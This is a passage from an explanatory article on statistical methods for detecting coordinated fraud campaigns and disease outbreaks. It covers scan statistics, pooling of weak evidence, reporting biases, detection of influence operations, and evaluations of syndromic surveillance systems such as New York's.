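Features that link reports, such as a shared receiving account, can help even more. Suppose the million reports concern 100,000 receiving accounts with ten payments each, and the campaign uses 100 of them. Adding the ten scores for each account raises the signal from 2.04 to 6.4 standard deviations. A cutoff of 4.5 would identify about 97 of the 100 mule accounts, with less than one innocent account expected on the list. The calculation assumes that payments into an innocent account are independent, which the furniture seller's are not, so the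 real list would contain more innocent people. It also assumes that the analyst knows to group by account. An operator can remove the advantage by using a new account for every victim. An analyst who tries many groupings has to correct for the search, which is what a scan statistic does.

Even good links may not identify everyone. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) studies patterns of connections hidden in a random network. For some patterns, including stars, in which many points connect to one center, a test can sometimes detect the pattern, but no method can reliably recover all of it. A mule account and its victims form a star, and each victim's single payment looks just like an unrelated payment to the same account. Computing power can also be a limit. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) gives evidence that sometimes no fast algorithm can locate a block of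 slightly raised values hidden in a large table, even though the data are sufficient to locate it.

### How fraud reports break the assumptions

Every score above depends on knowing what is normal, but fraud reports come from a changing and uneven set of sources. According to research cited by the FTC (2025), only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a Better Business Bureau or a government body. If that rate stayed constant, it would only shrink the sample, but a change in the rate can look like a campaign. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) says the agency's shared fraud database gained 70 data sources in 2025. An earlier FTC newsletter counted about 40 new sources for toll scams alone, from 30 states, so a jump in toll-scam reports that year could have come from more scams or from the new sources.

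A baseline can disappear when the reporting system changes, as happened in the UK. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates that there were 4.2 million frauds against individuals in England and Wales in the year to March 2025. Action Fraud, the public reporting service, recorded 299,046 offences. The police replaced Action Fraud with a new system on December 4, 2025, and ONS left recorded fraud out of a later bulletin while the police aligned the old data with the new.

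Losing past counts limits how surprising a new week's count can look. Donoho and Jin's review describes a method from disease surveillance that ranks the current count against past counts. If d of T past weeks had higher counts, the p-value is (d + 1)/(T + 1). With one year of weekly data, the p-value can't fall below 1/53, or about 0.02, but the evidence in the synthetic example lies among p-values around 0.001 or smaller.

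Reporting delays hide recent campaigns because analysts compare a week whose reports are still arriving with past weeks that are complete. Duplicate reports exaggerate the evidence. If four victims each tell their bank, the FTC and the FBI, an analyst who doesn't remove duplicates will count twelve reports. At a likelihood ratio of 3 per report, twelve reports raise the odds from 1 to 100,000 to more than 5 to 1, while four raise them only to about 1 to 1,200.

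But duplicate reports can also help measure uneven reporting. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) analyzes more than a million reports from residents of New York and Chicago about problems such as damaged trees and roads. A neighborhood with few reports may have few problems or few people who report them. But once someone has reported a problem, it is known to exist, so the rate of further reports about it shows how readily people there report. Some neighborhoods reported problems three times as quickly as others. Fraud analysts could try the same with victims who name the same mule account, although only the victim sees a scam payment, while many people walk past the same fallen tree.

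Recent theory relaxes some of the other assumptions. Qiu (2025), in *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation*, works out how higher criticism behaves by chance when scores are dependent and not normally distributed, which an analyst needs to know to set the alarm level. *Locally sharp goodness-of-fit testing in sup norm for high-dimensional counts* (2024) covers counts whose usual levels differ widely, as they would between a credit union and a national bank. *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (2024) extends the method to many data streams watched over time, only a few of which change.

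Correlation can even help an analyst who knows its structure. When a cold snap raises first-time payments at every bank, subtracting the average across banks leaves whatever is specific to a few of them. Donoho and Jin's review describes a version of higher criticism that uses known correlations, and *Bayesian Model Pursuit and Near-Oracle Sparse Signal Discovery Under Dependence* (2026) applies the idea to identifying individual signals.

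When we don't know how the reports depend on one another, there are strict limits on what pooling them can prove. *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives explicit bounds on how fast the number of tests can grow and how strongly they can be correlated. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) uses e-values, which are measures of evidence, such as likelihood ratios, whose expected value is at most 1 when there is no campaign. The average of several e-values is still a valid e-value however they depend on one another, and the paper cites a proof that, for any rule with the same guarantee, some weighted average does at least as well.

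Averaging loses a lot when the reports are weak, since the average of eleven ratios of 3 is 3, while their product is 177,147. Nearly all the gain from pooling weak reports therefore comes from knowing how independent they are. Averaging works better for combining the conclusions of whole institutions. If one bank has an e-value of 10,000 and seven others have 1, the average is still about 1,250.

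## How does a scan statistic find a cluster when nobody knows where to look?

An analyst who doesn't know which reports belong together can try many groupings and keep the most suspicious one, but in any large set of reports some grouping will look suspicious by chance. A scan statistic is a test that searches many groupings and corrects for having searched. Statisticians began using scans in the 1960s. Martin Kulldorff and Neville Nagarwalla adapted them to maps in *Spatial disease clusters* (1995), which uses leukaemia in upstate New York as its example. Health departments now use Kulldorff's method widely.

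### Fifty towns and one high count

Suppose a state fraud office receives 200 reports of fake bills a week from 50 towns of equal size, or 4 per town on average. One week, one town sends 12. If the reports arrive independently, each town's count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of unrelated events. A town that averages 4 reports will send 12 or more in about one week out of 1,100 (probability 0.000915). That would be strong evidence of a cluster if the office had chosen that town in advance.

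But the office noticed the town only because its count was high. Fifty towns over eight weeks give 400 weekly counts, so the expected number of counts this high by chance is 400 × 0.000915, or about 0.37. An office that looks back over eight weeks without any campaign therefore has about a 31% chance of finding at least one town like this.

Kulldorff's method starts with a list of windows, which are groups of towns and weeks that might contain a campaign. A computer draws a circle around each town and widens it to include the nearest town, then the next nearest, usually until the circle holds half the population. Each circle is paired with several durations, such as the latest week or the latest two weeks. In *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, Allévius and Höhle (2017) compare such a window to a cylinder whose base is the area and whose height is the time. With up to 25 circles around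 each of the 50 towns and eight durations per circle, the list could have 10,000 windows.

Each window needs an expected count, B. In the basic version, B is proportional to the number of people in the window, and the analyst scales these counts so that they add up to N, the total number of reports. The computer compares B with C, the number of reports that actually came from the window, by calculating a log-likelihood ratio:

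LLR = C ln(C/B) + (N − C) ln((N − C)/(N − B))

If C is no larger than B, the score is zero. For the town with 12 reports, it is

12 ln(12/4) + 188 ln(188/196) = 13.18 − 7.83 = 5.35

The data are about 210 times as probable if the town has its own higher rate as they are if all 50 towns share one rate. But an investigator can't multiply the odds of a campaign by 210, because the formula uses whichever rate fits the town best, and the search picked the town for its high count.

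The formula works for windows of any size, so it can combine weak signals from several towns. Suppose four neighboring towns send 8 reports each. In an average week, two or three of the 50 towns send 8 or more by chance, so none of the four would stand out alone. Together they have 32 reports against an expected 16, which gives a score of 6.9, higher than the score for the town with 12 reports.

The scan statistic is the highest score of any window. To estimate how often chance alone would produce a score that high, the computer scatters the same number of reports at random over the towns, searches every window again and records the new highest score. Analysts often repeat this 999 times, as in *A Markov Chain Modeling Approach for Predicting Relative Risks of Spatial Clusters* (2025), a public health paper. If 40 of the 999 random data sets produce a higher score than the real data, the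 p-value is (40 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.041.

This corrects for the search because every random data set goes through the same search as the real one. If the office scans only single towns in a single week, some town reaches 12 in about 4% of the simulations. If it scans single towns in each of eight weeks, that rises to about 30%. Adding circles and longer durations would raise the p-value further, since a high score could arise by chance in more ways.

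| Reports from one town in a week | Log-likelihood ratio | Chance for a town named in advance | Expected number among 50 towns in one week | Expected number over eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.36 | 0.021 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 5.35 | 0.0009 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 14 | 7.80 | 0.00008 | 0.004 | 0.03 |

To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, the office needs 9 reports from a town it named in advance, 12 from any of the 50 towns in one week, or 14 from any town in any of the eight weeks. Searching 400 times as many combinations of town and week raises the threshold by only five reports, because very high counts quickly become rare under the Poisson model.

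An office that repeats the scan every week at the 5% level will still have two or three false alarms a year. Kulldorff proposed also comparing each week's score with simulated scores from earlier weeks, but Allévius and Höhle describe a long dispute over whether that gives the intended false alarm rate.

### Searching without a map

The heating-oil crew's victims live in one supplier's delivery area. Other campaigns pick their targets from a list of email addresses, so the victims may not live near one another. The analyst then wants to search every possible group of towns, banks or accounts, but 50 towns alone form about 10¹⁵ groups.

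Neill (2012), in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection*, showed how to find the best of these groups by scoring only 50. The computer sorts the towns by the ratio of their actual to their expected reports, then scores the top town, the top two, the top three and so on. One of these 50 groups always has the highest possible score, because if a group contains one town and leaves out another with a higher ratio, either dropping the first or adding the second gives a score at least as high. The method works with Kulldorff's formula and several others.

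Even when the search is fast, checking so many groups produces high scores by chance. In a week with no campaign, the best of all the groups of 50 towns would typically score about 16, because it collects the towns that happened to be above average. A score of 5.35 would therefore not be evidence of a campaign. To address this, Neill also ran the search within neighborhoods, and in tests on disease data this found emerging outbreaks two days sooner than existing methods.

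Fraud analysts need some limit other than geography on which reports can form a group. *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection* (McFowland, Speakman and Neill, 2013) describes a scan for records with no geography. It searches for a set of records that are unusual in the same few attributes. For payments, the attributes might be the age of the receiving account, the hour and the type of device. The score depends on how many low p-values a group contains, so it resembles higher criticism applied to one group at a time.

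Another limit is to require that the members of a group be connected. In *Near-Optimal and Practical Algorithms for Graph Scan Statistics with Connectivity Constraints*, Cadena, Chen and Vullikanti search every connected part of a network for more activity than history predicts. In a fraud scan, the network could link two bank accounts if the same phone has logged in to both.

Suppose 100,000 accounts each normally receive three payments from first-time payers in three weeks, and each of the crew's mule accounts receives nine. About 380 innocent accounts would also receive nine or more by chance, so a single mule account wouldn't stand out. But if one phone has opened five of the mule accounts, the group has 45 such payments against an expected 15, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tries. The calculation treats the five accounts as independent, and a family that shares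 a phone and sells secondhand furniture would break that assumption.

Network scans also need a correction for the number of groups searched, because a large network has so many connected groups that some will contain many low p-values by luck. According to *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (2022), a common family of scores doesn't make this correction, so it misses subtle signals and returns groups with too many normal members. The paper's corrected scores found the anomalous groups more accurately in real and partly synthetic networks.

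A scan can also group reports by what they describe. *Semantic Scan* (2016) extends the method to streams of text by sorting reports into topics and then scanning for places where a topic has become unusually common. A topic such as "overdue fuel bill, call this number" could still match after a language model reworded the message, while a fingerprint of the message would not. The topic would also include genuine overdue bills, so the scan can detect only a change in the number of reports on it. An analyst could group reports by behavior in the same way, for example by counting customers who received a call, added a payee and paid within an hour.

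### Choosing a baseline for fraud reports

In a disease scan, the place is a town and the population at risk is everyone who lives there. In a fraud scan, the place could be a receiving account, a device, a web domain, an impersonated company or a topic. The population at risk is everything that could produce a report without a campaign, such as all payments to new payees or all customers of a supplier. Analysts often don't know the size of this population, and they have four main ways to estimate what is normal. The US National Cancer Institute's page *SaTScan* explains that Kulldorff's free scanning program of the same name offers the first three.

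| Baseline | What the analyst needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Population at risk | The number of customers or payments behind each count | A bank whose customers report more readily looks like a cluster |
| Cases and controls | Confirmed frauds and innocent cases from the same source | Groups that investigators checked most closely look worst |
| Cases only | The date and group of each report | A new reporting channel looks like a cluster, and a rise everywhere looks normal |
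| Past counts | Earlier reports, ideally for at least a year | A change in season, news coverage or reporting rules looks like a cluster |

The cases-only method, which Allévius and Höhle call the space-time permutation scan, works out the expected count from the reports themselves:

expected reports = (group's total × week's total) / total of all reports

Suppose one bank accounts for 400 of 1,600 reports over eight weeks, and all banks together send 300 this week. The bank's expected count this week is 400 × 300 / 1,600, or 75. This adjusts for the bank's size and the week's total, so a large bank doesn't look suspicious just for its size, and neither does a news story that prompts reports at every bank. But the same adjustment hides a campaign that strikes every bank in proportion to its size. A scan across the eight sending banks could therefore miss the heating-oil crew, while a scan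 across receiving accounts might catch it.

Kulldorff's original formula has the same weakness, because it compares the inside of a window with the outside. In Neill (2009), in *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection*, the alternative is a score that compares each window only with its own past:

LLR = C ln(C/B) + B − C

For the town with 12 reports, this gives 5.18, almost the same as before. The two formulas give different results when an increase is widespread. Neill added simulated outbreaks to real records from one Pennsylvania county and allowed one false alarm a month. When the outbreak reached every zip code, Kulldorff's formula detected between 11% and 61% of outbreaks, depending on the data and the forecasting method, and the alternative detected between 83% and 100%.

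A scan that relies on past counts is more vulnerable to mistakes in them. If one of the 50 towns has grown and now averages 6 reports a week while the office still expects 4, the town will reach 12 reports in about one week out of 50, rather than the one in 1,100 the office would expect. It will keep reappearing as a cluster until someone corrects its expected count.

Clustered reporting is an even bigger problem. Harmless coordination, such as neighbors warning one another about the same suspicious letter, makes reports arrive in bursts. Suppose the average is still 4 reports per town, but the variance is 8 instead of the 4 that the Poisson model assumes. Under a standard model for such counts, the probability of 12 or more reports rises from 0.0009 to 0.018. With 50 towns, the office would see at least one count that high in about six weeks out of ten.

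Neill's tests on real data suggest that this problem isn't unusual. He ran the standard simulations on days with no added outbreak, using an alarm level that should have flagged 5% of them. On emergency department visits, the Poisson scans flagged 5% to 7%. On sales of thermometers and of cough and fever medicines, the various scans flagged between 11% and 57%. The simulated data were much more regular than real sales, so ordinary days looked unusual by comparison. For one scan to raise only one false alarm a month on cough medicine, Neill would have had to set its p-value threshold near 4 × 10⁻¹³.

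He recommends dropping the simulations where there is enough history, and setting the alarm at a level that real scores rarely reached over at least a year. Fraud offices will often struggle to do this because the channels through which people report keep changing. They may also have too many windows with no reports, since most receiving accounts have none in any given week. When Allévius and Höhle scanned for meningococcal disease by district in Germany, they got alarms for much of a two-year period, and they suspect that the Poisson model was wrong for data with so many zeros.

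Even a well-run scan may miss most clusters. In New York City hospital data, a scan caught 3% of simulated local outbreaks at a 5% false alarm rate, according to *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* (Mathes, Lall and colleagues, 2017).

### Scans of payments and computer networks

A scan for benefit fraud in Mississippi searched dollar amounts instead of locations. Statisticians examined about 250 million food stamp transactions for narrow ranges of amounts that occurred unusually often, a pattern linked to fraud in past cases. The scan scores each cluster and each transaction by how anomalous it is, so auditors know where to look first. A shop that sells a popular $20 box of groceries would presumably produce a cluster too, without any fraud.

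Scans of computer networks look for a machine or a small group of machines with too many connections. Joshua Neil's dissertation, *Scan statistics for the online detection of locally anomalous subgraphs*, had funding from Los Alamos National Laboratory and describes a scan of a real network the size of a corporation's. He reported that the detection matched exactly the kind of behavior he hoped to find. The result is encouraging, but one detection isn't enough to estimate sensitivity or a false alarm rate.

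*Anomaly Detection in Large Scale Networks with Latent Space Models* (2019) tested an older network scan on records that included an attack by a red team (testers who play the attacker). The scan counts the connections among each computer's neighbors. Most of the malicious connections came from one computer, so the scan either missed that computer or flagged every connection it had made. The paper's own, more elaborate method found the attack on the first day but mostly missed the same computer's attacks on the following days.

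Neither network test shows how a scan would perform against an attacker who spreads the work over many machines at many companies. Social media data is better for testing this, because platforms have labelled whole groups of accounts as belonging to one operation.

### Twenty-six influence operations

The most detailed recent test of scanning for campaigns is *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026), which covers 26 labelled influence operations and seven kinds of activity, including sharing a link, using a hashtag and reposting a message. For every pair of accounts that had acted on the same item, the researchers calculated a p-value from how close together in time the two had acted. The pair's score is −ln p − 1, which for unrelated accounts has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

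A campaign of k accounts among n should then appear as a group whose pairs all score a little high. A full scan adds up the scores in every possible group of k accounts and keeps the highest total. In large data sets, it detects the group if the average pair scores more than

2√(ln(n/k)/(k − 1))

A scan statistic can find a group of 100 accounts among 10,000 if the scores for pairs within the group average 0.43 standard deviations above normal, which is too little to notice in any one pair. But this requires searching about 10²⁴² possible groups, more than any computer can check. Methods fast enough to run need an average of about 1.0. Below about 0.31, no method works well, because its chances of a false alarm and of a miss add up to at least 34%.

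Iannucci and colleagues used fast approximations and tried four definitions of how unrelated accounts behave. Under the loosest, an account could act at any time between the first and last action of that kind in the data. The second considers only the period when the account was active. The third also keeps each account's daily rhythm. Under the fourth, accounts react to an item when everyone else does, so that a viral post isn't mistaken for coordination. For the same operations, the share of cases in which fast methods should detect the operation fell from 84% under the first definition to 81%, 54% and 36% under the second, third and fourth.

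The two loosest definitions fitted ordinary accounts worst but found the labelled accounts best. For reposts, the researchers reached a median F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity and equals 1 only if both are perfect. The researchers gave their method the number of labelled accounts to look for, which helped it somewhat. They suspect that the labels make the loose definitions look better than they are, because platforms may mostly catch operations that don't imitate the timing of ordinary users.

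The most important result for anyone who plans to act on a scan is that the group it finds is often not the real operation. The researchers built 199 networks from the 26 operations. Depending on the baseline, one of their fast methods found a significantly dense group in 186 to 192 of them, but in only 91 to 146 networks, that group overlapped with the real operation more than a random choice of accounts would. The accounts in these groups were usually acting together more than chance predicted, but in many networks they were ordinary users whose behavior the baseline had failed to describe.

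Pooling the seven kinds of activity helped less than theory predicts, because a typical pair of accounts was active together in only one or two of them, and different parts of an operation did different things. If every pair had been active together in all seven, the signal needed for detection would have fallen by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. Pooling moved more operations into the range where fast methods should detect them. But in the group that the fast method picked out of the pooled data, the median share of accounts that belonged to the operation was only 4% to 22%, depending on the baseline.

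## What has early-warning surveillance in public health caught, and at what false alarm rate?

Public health has the longest record of looking for a common cause in cases that prove nothing on their own. One feverish patient is not evidence of an epidemic, just as one payment to a new payee is not evidence of a scam. In syndromic surveillance, agencies watch early, non-specific health data, such as emergency visits by symptom, for signs of an outbreak. Two decades of evaluations show that these systems detect citywide epidemics but miss most small outbreaks and raise far more alarms than investigators can trace to a cause.

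### From a complaint to an alarm

New York City's health department built its system after the attacks of September 11, 2001, amid widespread concern about bioterrorism. *Syndromic Surveillance in Public Health Practice, New York City* (Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004) describes the first year, when 39 emergency departments reported 2.5 million visits. Each hospital sent a daily file with every patient's age, sex, home zip code, arrival time and chief complaint (a short note of what the patient said was wrong).

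A program searched these notes for key words and common misspellings, and sorted each visit into one category. "SOB", for shortness of breath, counted as respiratory. "Sneeze" and "stuffy" counted as a common cold, which the department left out so that colds wouldn't hide more serious respiratory illness. The department concentrated on four syndromes (groups of symptoms): respiratory illness, fever, diarrhea and vomiting.

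The software then looked for citywide increases by comparing the ratio of, for example, fever visits to other visits over the latest one, two or three days with the same ratio over a two-week baseline. To find local clusters, it ran a spatial scan by hospital and by zip code. It based each area's expected count on that area's own recent history, so a neighborhood where people always use emergency rooms heavily didn't look like an outbreak.

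The department set the alarm level at p < 0.01, or about one false alarm every 100 days for each syndrome, because its staff could keep up with that many investigations. After an alarm, an analyst and a physician read the list of patients and looked for coding errors, such as "denies fever" counted as fever. They called the hospitals, asked whether the increase was continuing, and checked other data, such as medicine sales. If they were still worried, staff reviewed medical charts or went to the hospital to collect specimens. The system's direct cost to the department was about $130,000 a year.

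### How alarm rules work

The simplest rule raises an alarm when today's count is far above the recent average. Suppose a city normally has 100 fever visits a day, with a standard deviation of 10. An alarm threshold three standard deviations above the average is 130 visits. Counts of 112, 109, 113, 111 and 114 over the next five days would not trigger the alarm, even though five high days in a row are suspicious.

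A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small increases:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + z − k)

Here z is today's excess in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often 0.5. In the example, the sum is 0.7 on the first day, then 1.1, 1.9, 2.5 and 3.4, so an alarm set at 3 goes off on the fifth day.

A moving average smooths the counts instead. Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, used this version:

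smoothed count = ω × today's count + (1 − ω) × yesterday's smoothed count

With ω = 0.4, the smoothed count reaches about 111.5 on the fifth day. Smoothing halves the standard deviation to 5, so the smoothed count is 2.3 standard deviations above normal, compared with 1.4 for that day's raw count.

Neither rule would help much with the heating-oil crew. Its first-time payments are hard to notice even in a three-week total, and they add only 0.16 standard deviations to a typical day. That is less than the k of 0.5, so the CUSUM keeps falling back to zero.

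### Seattle's test of six rules

Jackson and colleagues compared six rules for detecting outbreaks, using records from nine emergency departments in King County, which includes Seattle. They simulated 310 outbreaks of 5 to 50 extra cases, lasting 1 to 32 days, and added each one to the real 2004 counts for four syndromes. They repeated this with starting dates throughout the year, producing 226,920 data sets.

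To compare the rules fairly, they set each one to raise an alarm on 1 in 100 of the days to which they had added no outbreak. They call this an alert rate rather than a false alarm rate because the real records contained flu seasons and probably unidentified outbreaks.

| Rule | How it judges today's count | Simulated outbreaks detected |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Against the previous seven days | 34% |
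| C2 | Against seven days, skipping the latest two | 39% |
| C3 | By adding up three days of C2 scores | 36% |
| Moving average, ω = 0.4 | Smoothed, against 28 earlier days | 41% |
| Moving average, ω = 0.9 | Lightly smoothed, against 28 earlier days | 45% |
| Regression | Against three years of data, allowing for weekday, month, holidays and trend | 54% |

The regression probably did best because emergency visits vary by day of the week, and the other rules don't account for this. But the number of ordinary cases mattered more than the choice of rule. For a syndrome with two ordinary cases a day, the rules caught 62% to 85% of outbreaks. For one with 60 a day, they caught 11% to 28%. When flu-like illness doubled from 35 cases to 70 in one day, the regression detected it 84% of the time. When the extra cases arrived over two days, it detected them 55% to 74% of the time. As Jackson and colleagues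 point out, a doctor or an epidemiologist looking at a chart would probably notice a sudden surge anyway. The rules missed the slow or moderate increases, where people most need help.

Mathes and colleagues at New York's health department got worse results when they tested ten methods on the department's own records with simulated outbreaks, most of them smaller. They allowed false alarms on 5% of days. The best method detected 19% of citywide outbreaks, and the CUSUM detected fewer than 2%. Precision, the share of alarms that coincided with an outbreak, was below 7% for every method.

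Precision was low partly because each test series had only one simulated outbreak in 730 days and about 36 days of false alarms. The best method caught 95% of the largest one-day spikes, but its precision for them was only 3%. The real records also contained real outbreaks, and the test counted alarms about those as false.

### Three years of alarms in New York

On December 25, 2001, the system raised a citywide respiratory alarm, two weeks before laboratories reported more positive flu tests and three weeks before a network of doctors reported more flu-like illness. It also detected waves of stomach illness consistent with norovirus and rotavirus, and the department used this information to alert doctors.

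In the first year, the scans for respiratory illness and fever raised 43 local alarms, several times as many as chance should have produced. None lasted more than a day in the same area, and the investigators found no outbreak behind any of them. Steiner-Sichel, Greenko and colleagues, in *Field Investigations of Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance Signals*, report the same for more than 40 local alarms that the department investigated in 2002 and 2003. This doesn't prove that all the alarms were false, because few patients gave specimens and many had gone home before anyone called.

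The most useful check is to start with known outbreaks and see whether the system detected them. In *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, Balter, Weiss and colleagues examined 49 outbreaks of vomiting or diarrhea that people had reported to the city's health department by ordinary means between November 2001 and August 2004. The surveillance system raised 236 alarms for stomach illness in that period but detected none of the 49 outbreaks.

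In 36 of the outbreaks, few or no patients went to an emergency department. In others, patients went to a hospital outside the system or arrived over several days or weeks. Sometimes staff recorded a group of patients under a label such as "school incident", which the program couldn't match to a syndrome. Steiner-Sichel and colleagues describe a similar failure after a nursing home outbreak. Ambulances took residents to a participating hospital, but its staff entered the type of ambulance call instead of the patients' symptoms.

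In one school outbreak, 150 children fell ill and 65 went to the same emergency department, which wasn't part of the surveillance system. Balter and colleagues later obtained its records and reran the analysis. On the first day, the scan found six diarrhea cases in the school's zip code against an expected 0.2, which was highly significant. But the health department would probably not have investigated, because the cluster would have ranked only 25th in size among the 138 local alarms.

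The alarm was weak because the program counted diarrhea and vomiting separately, which split the outbreak's cases between two counts, and compared children with patients of all ages. A scan of children aged 5 to 17 gave stronger alarms on both the first and second days, but the department couldn't know in advance which group to watch. Simulated daily scans for four age groups and three combinations of symptoms produced 296 additional alarms a year.

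### The price of a day's warning

Doctors would eventually recognize a large anthrax attack from severely ill patients' blood tests, so statistical surveillance is useful only if it is faster. In *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues (2006) simulated 3,000 attacks that infected an average of 15,000 to 49,000 people, depending on the amount released. They added the resulting clinic visits to real records from clinics around Norfolk, Virginia. Blood tests revealed the attack after about four days.

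| False alarms | Attacks that surveillance detected at all | Attacks it detected before doctors did | Average time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 10 days | 94% to 100% | 51% to 59% | About 1 day |
| One every 40 days | 82% to 98% | 19% to 28% | About 8 hours |

Detecting an anthrax attack a day earlier matters a great deal, because delayed treatment can lead to thousands of deaths. But if a city suffered one such attack in 50 years, a system that raised a false alarm every ten days would produce about 1,800 of them for each real attack. Staff who had investigated hundreds of false alarms might well respond slowly to the next alarm. Buckeridge and colleagues also note that some health departments wait a day for a second alarm before they act, which could use up all the time gained by earlier detection.

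England's syndromic surveillance system draws on a telephone helpline, family doctors during and outside office hours, and emergency departments. In *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems*, Colón-González, Lake and colleagues (2018) found that it caught every simulated flu pandemic, but even the fastest source, family doctors' consultations, took 47 to 102 days, depending on how contagious the virus was. By then, 9,400 to 14,200 people had symptoms.

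The same researchers simulated contamination of a local water supply with *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes diarrhea. An outbreak had to cause symptoms in at least 700 to 1,300 people, depending on the area, to have a 50% chance of detection, and detection then took 18 to 21 days. They estimated that only about 2% of people with this illness would see a family doctor and about one in 10,000 would go to an emergency department.

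Poorer countries may have no quick alternative to such systems. The Solomon Islands introduced one in 2011. Nurses count cases of a few syndromes and report them every week. Craig, Joshua and colleagues (2018), in *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting*, added simulated outbreaks to its records. The alarm rule caught 11.8% of small outbreaks, which raised the number of cases by half, and 40.5% of very large ones, which added twice the usual number. The false alert rate was 10.8%. Staff told the researchers that it was unclear who should respond to an alarm. Officials hesitated to commit resources without laboratory confirmation, which could take up to three weeks because specimens often had to go overseas.

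### Tests on real outbreaks

*The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks*, a systematic review of 18 articles, found sensitivity above 70% in simulations but below 50% in studies of past data. Simulation results depend heavily on the outbreaks researchers invent, so tests on real outbreaks are more convincing, though there are few of them.

The most favorable evidence comes from the Netherlands. *Syndromic Surveillance for Local Outbreaks of Lower-Respiratory Infections* (van den Wijngaard, van Asten and colleagues, 2010) ran a space-time scan over 290,762 hospital admissions from 1999 to 2006, as if the data were arriving in real time. It tested whether the scan would find two known outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia. One had made 188 people ill after a flower show in 1999, and the other had affected 30 people in Amsterdam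 in 2006.

The scan found both outbreaks, and with daily analysis it would have detected the flower show outbreak two days before the national alarm and the Amsterdam outbreak three days after it. It found 35 clusters over the whole period, about five a year, few enough for a health agency to investigate. Of these, 21 coincided with flu or another common respiratory virus, and 11 had no known explanation. One came from a clerical error that listed a single patient under 28 identifiers.

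This is much better than New York's record, perhaps because the Dutch used hospital admissions, which are rarer and more serious than emergency visits. But the test was retrospective and included only two known outbreaks. It also used discharge diagnoses, which assumes that hospitals could have classified patients equally well on the day of admission.

A surveillance system in two provinces of rural China collected reports from health facilities, primary schools and pharmacies. According to *A cost-effectiveness analysis of three components of a syndromic surveillance system*, the system raised 40 alarms in 15 months, and investigators confirmed five of them, or one in eight, as outbreaks of chickenpox, flu or mumps. Four of the five came from the records of a single primary school.

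*Syndromic Surveillance* (Getsova and Rangelova, 2026), a review of selected studies, gives an average sensitivity of 47% and specificity of 92% for systems that use emergency data. That specificity is equivalent to a false alarm rate of 8%, which would mean a false alarm about every 12 days if each day is counted separately. The average doesn't predict how any particular system will perform, because it gives equal weight to very different studies, including one that measured how well patients' complaints matched their diagnoses rather than how well a system found outbreaks. Another study in the review found 100% sensitivity for seasonal flu and 0% for a different seasonal virus. The review also reports that signals often came 2 to 14 days before laboratory confirmation.

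### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google tried to track flu through web searches instead of hospitals. According to *Social media*, a review of online outbreak surveillance, the company compared 50 million common search queries with official US figures for flu-like illness and built a model from the 45 that matched best. The model's estimates came out one to two weeks before the official figures.

*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic and put the peak of the 2012–13 season three weeks late. *The Parable of Google Flu* reports that in February 2013 the model's estimate of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the official figure. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

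News coverage of flu probably prompted healthy people to search for it. Lazer (2014), in *Mistaken Analysis*, adds that Google assumed a constant relationship between searches and illness even though its search engine was changing. Lazer and Kennedy (2014) found that three-week-old official data predicted current flu better than Google Flu Trends did. Combining the two sources and regularly recalibrating the model against cases doctors had seen worked better than either source alone.

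### Are the systems worth running?

Critics argue that surveillance fails at its original purpose, early warning. They say that hospitals and clinicians report local outbreaks by telephone while the statistics show nothing, and that the alarms that do occur are hard to investigate. In February 2004, New York's system recorded 1,803 vomiting cases, against an expected 1,487. The health department sent 20 specimen kits to clinics. Ten children returned kits, not all with usable samples, and on March 24, more than five weeks after the alarm, the department learned that four of the children had norovirus. Steiner-Sichel and colleagues, who worked for the department, concluded that surveillance's advantage in speed might be only theoretical.

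In England, about 0.8% of alarms for unusual counts lead to public health action, according to Colón-González and colleagues. The other 99.2% aren't necessarily false, since a real increase in colds may need no response, but the figure gives an idea of how much sorting people must do. *Syndromic surveillance systems to detect outbreaks of gastroenteritis in high-income countries* (Mutawalli, Dyda and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten studies, mostly of medicine sales and telephone helplines. At least seven don't report any public health response, so they can't show whether earlier warning prevented illness.

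Defenders reply that these systems shouldn't be judged by how well they detect small outbreaks. Many health departments use them mainly to follow large seasonal epidemics, as *Evaluating the New York City Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance* explains in describing the 2009–10 flu season. Once officials know that flu has arrived, daily counts show how fast it is spreading and which age groups and districts it is affecting. Health managers in the Solomon Islands likewise told Craig and colleagues that their system was most valuable in big outbreaks.

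Surveillance can also offer reassurance that an outbreak isn't under way. In March 2003, days after the World Health Organization's global alert about the pneumonia later named SARS, New York's scan found 23 fever cases at two hospitals in a mainly Asian neighborhood, where about seven were expected. Investigators phoned patients, reviewed 16 medical records and found no sign of SARS. The excess didn't continue, which Steiner-Sichel and colleagues consider more reassuring than an immediate investigation usually is. The reassurance is limited, though, because the same system missed 49 smaller outbreaks.

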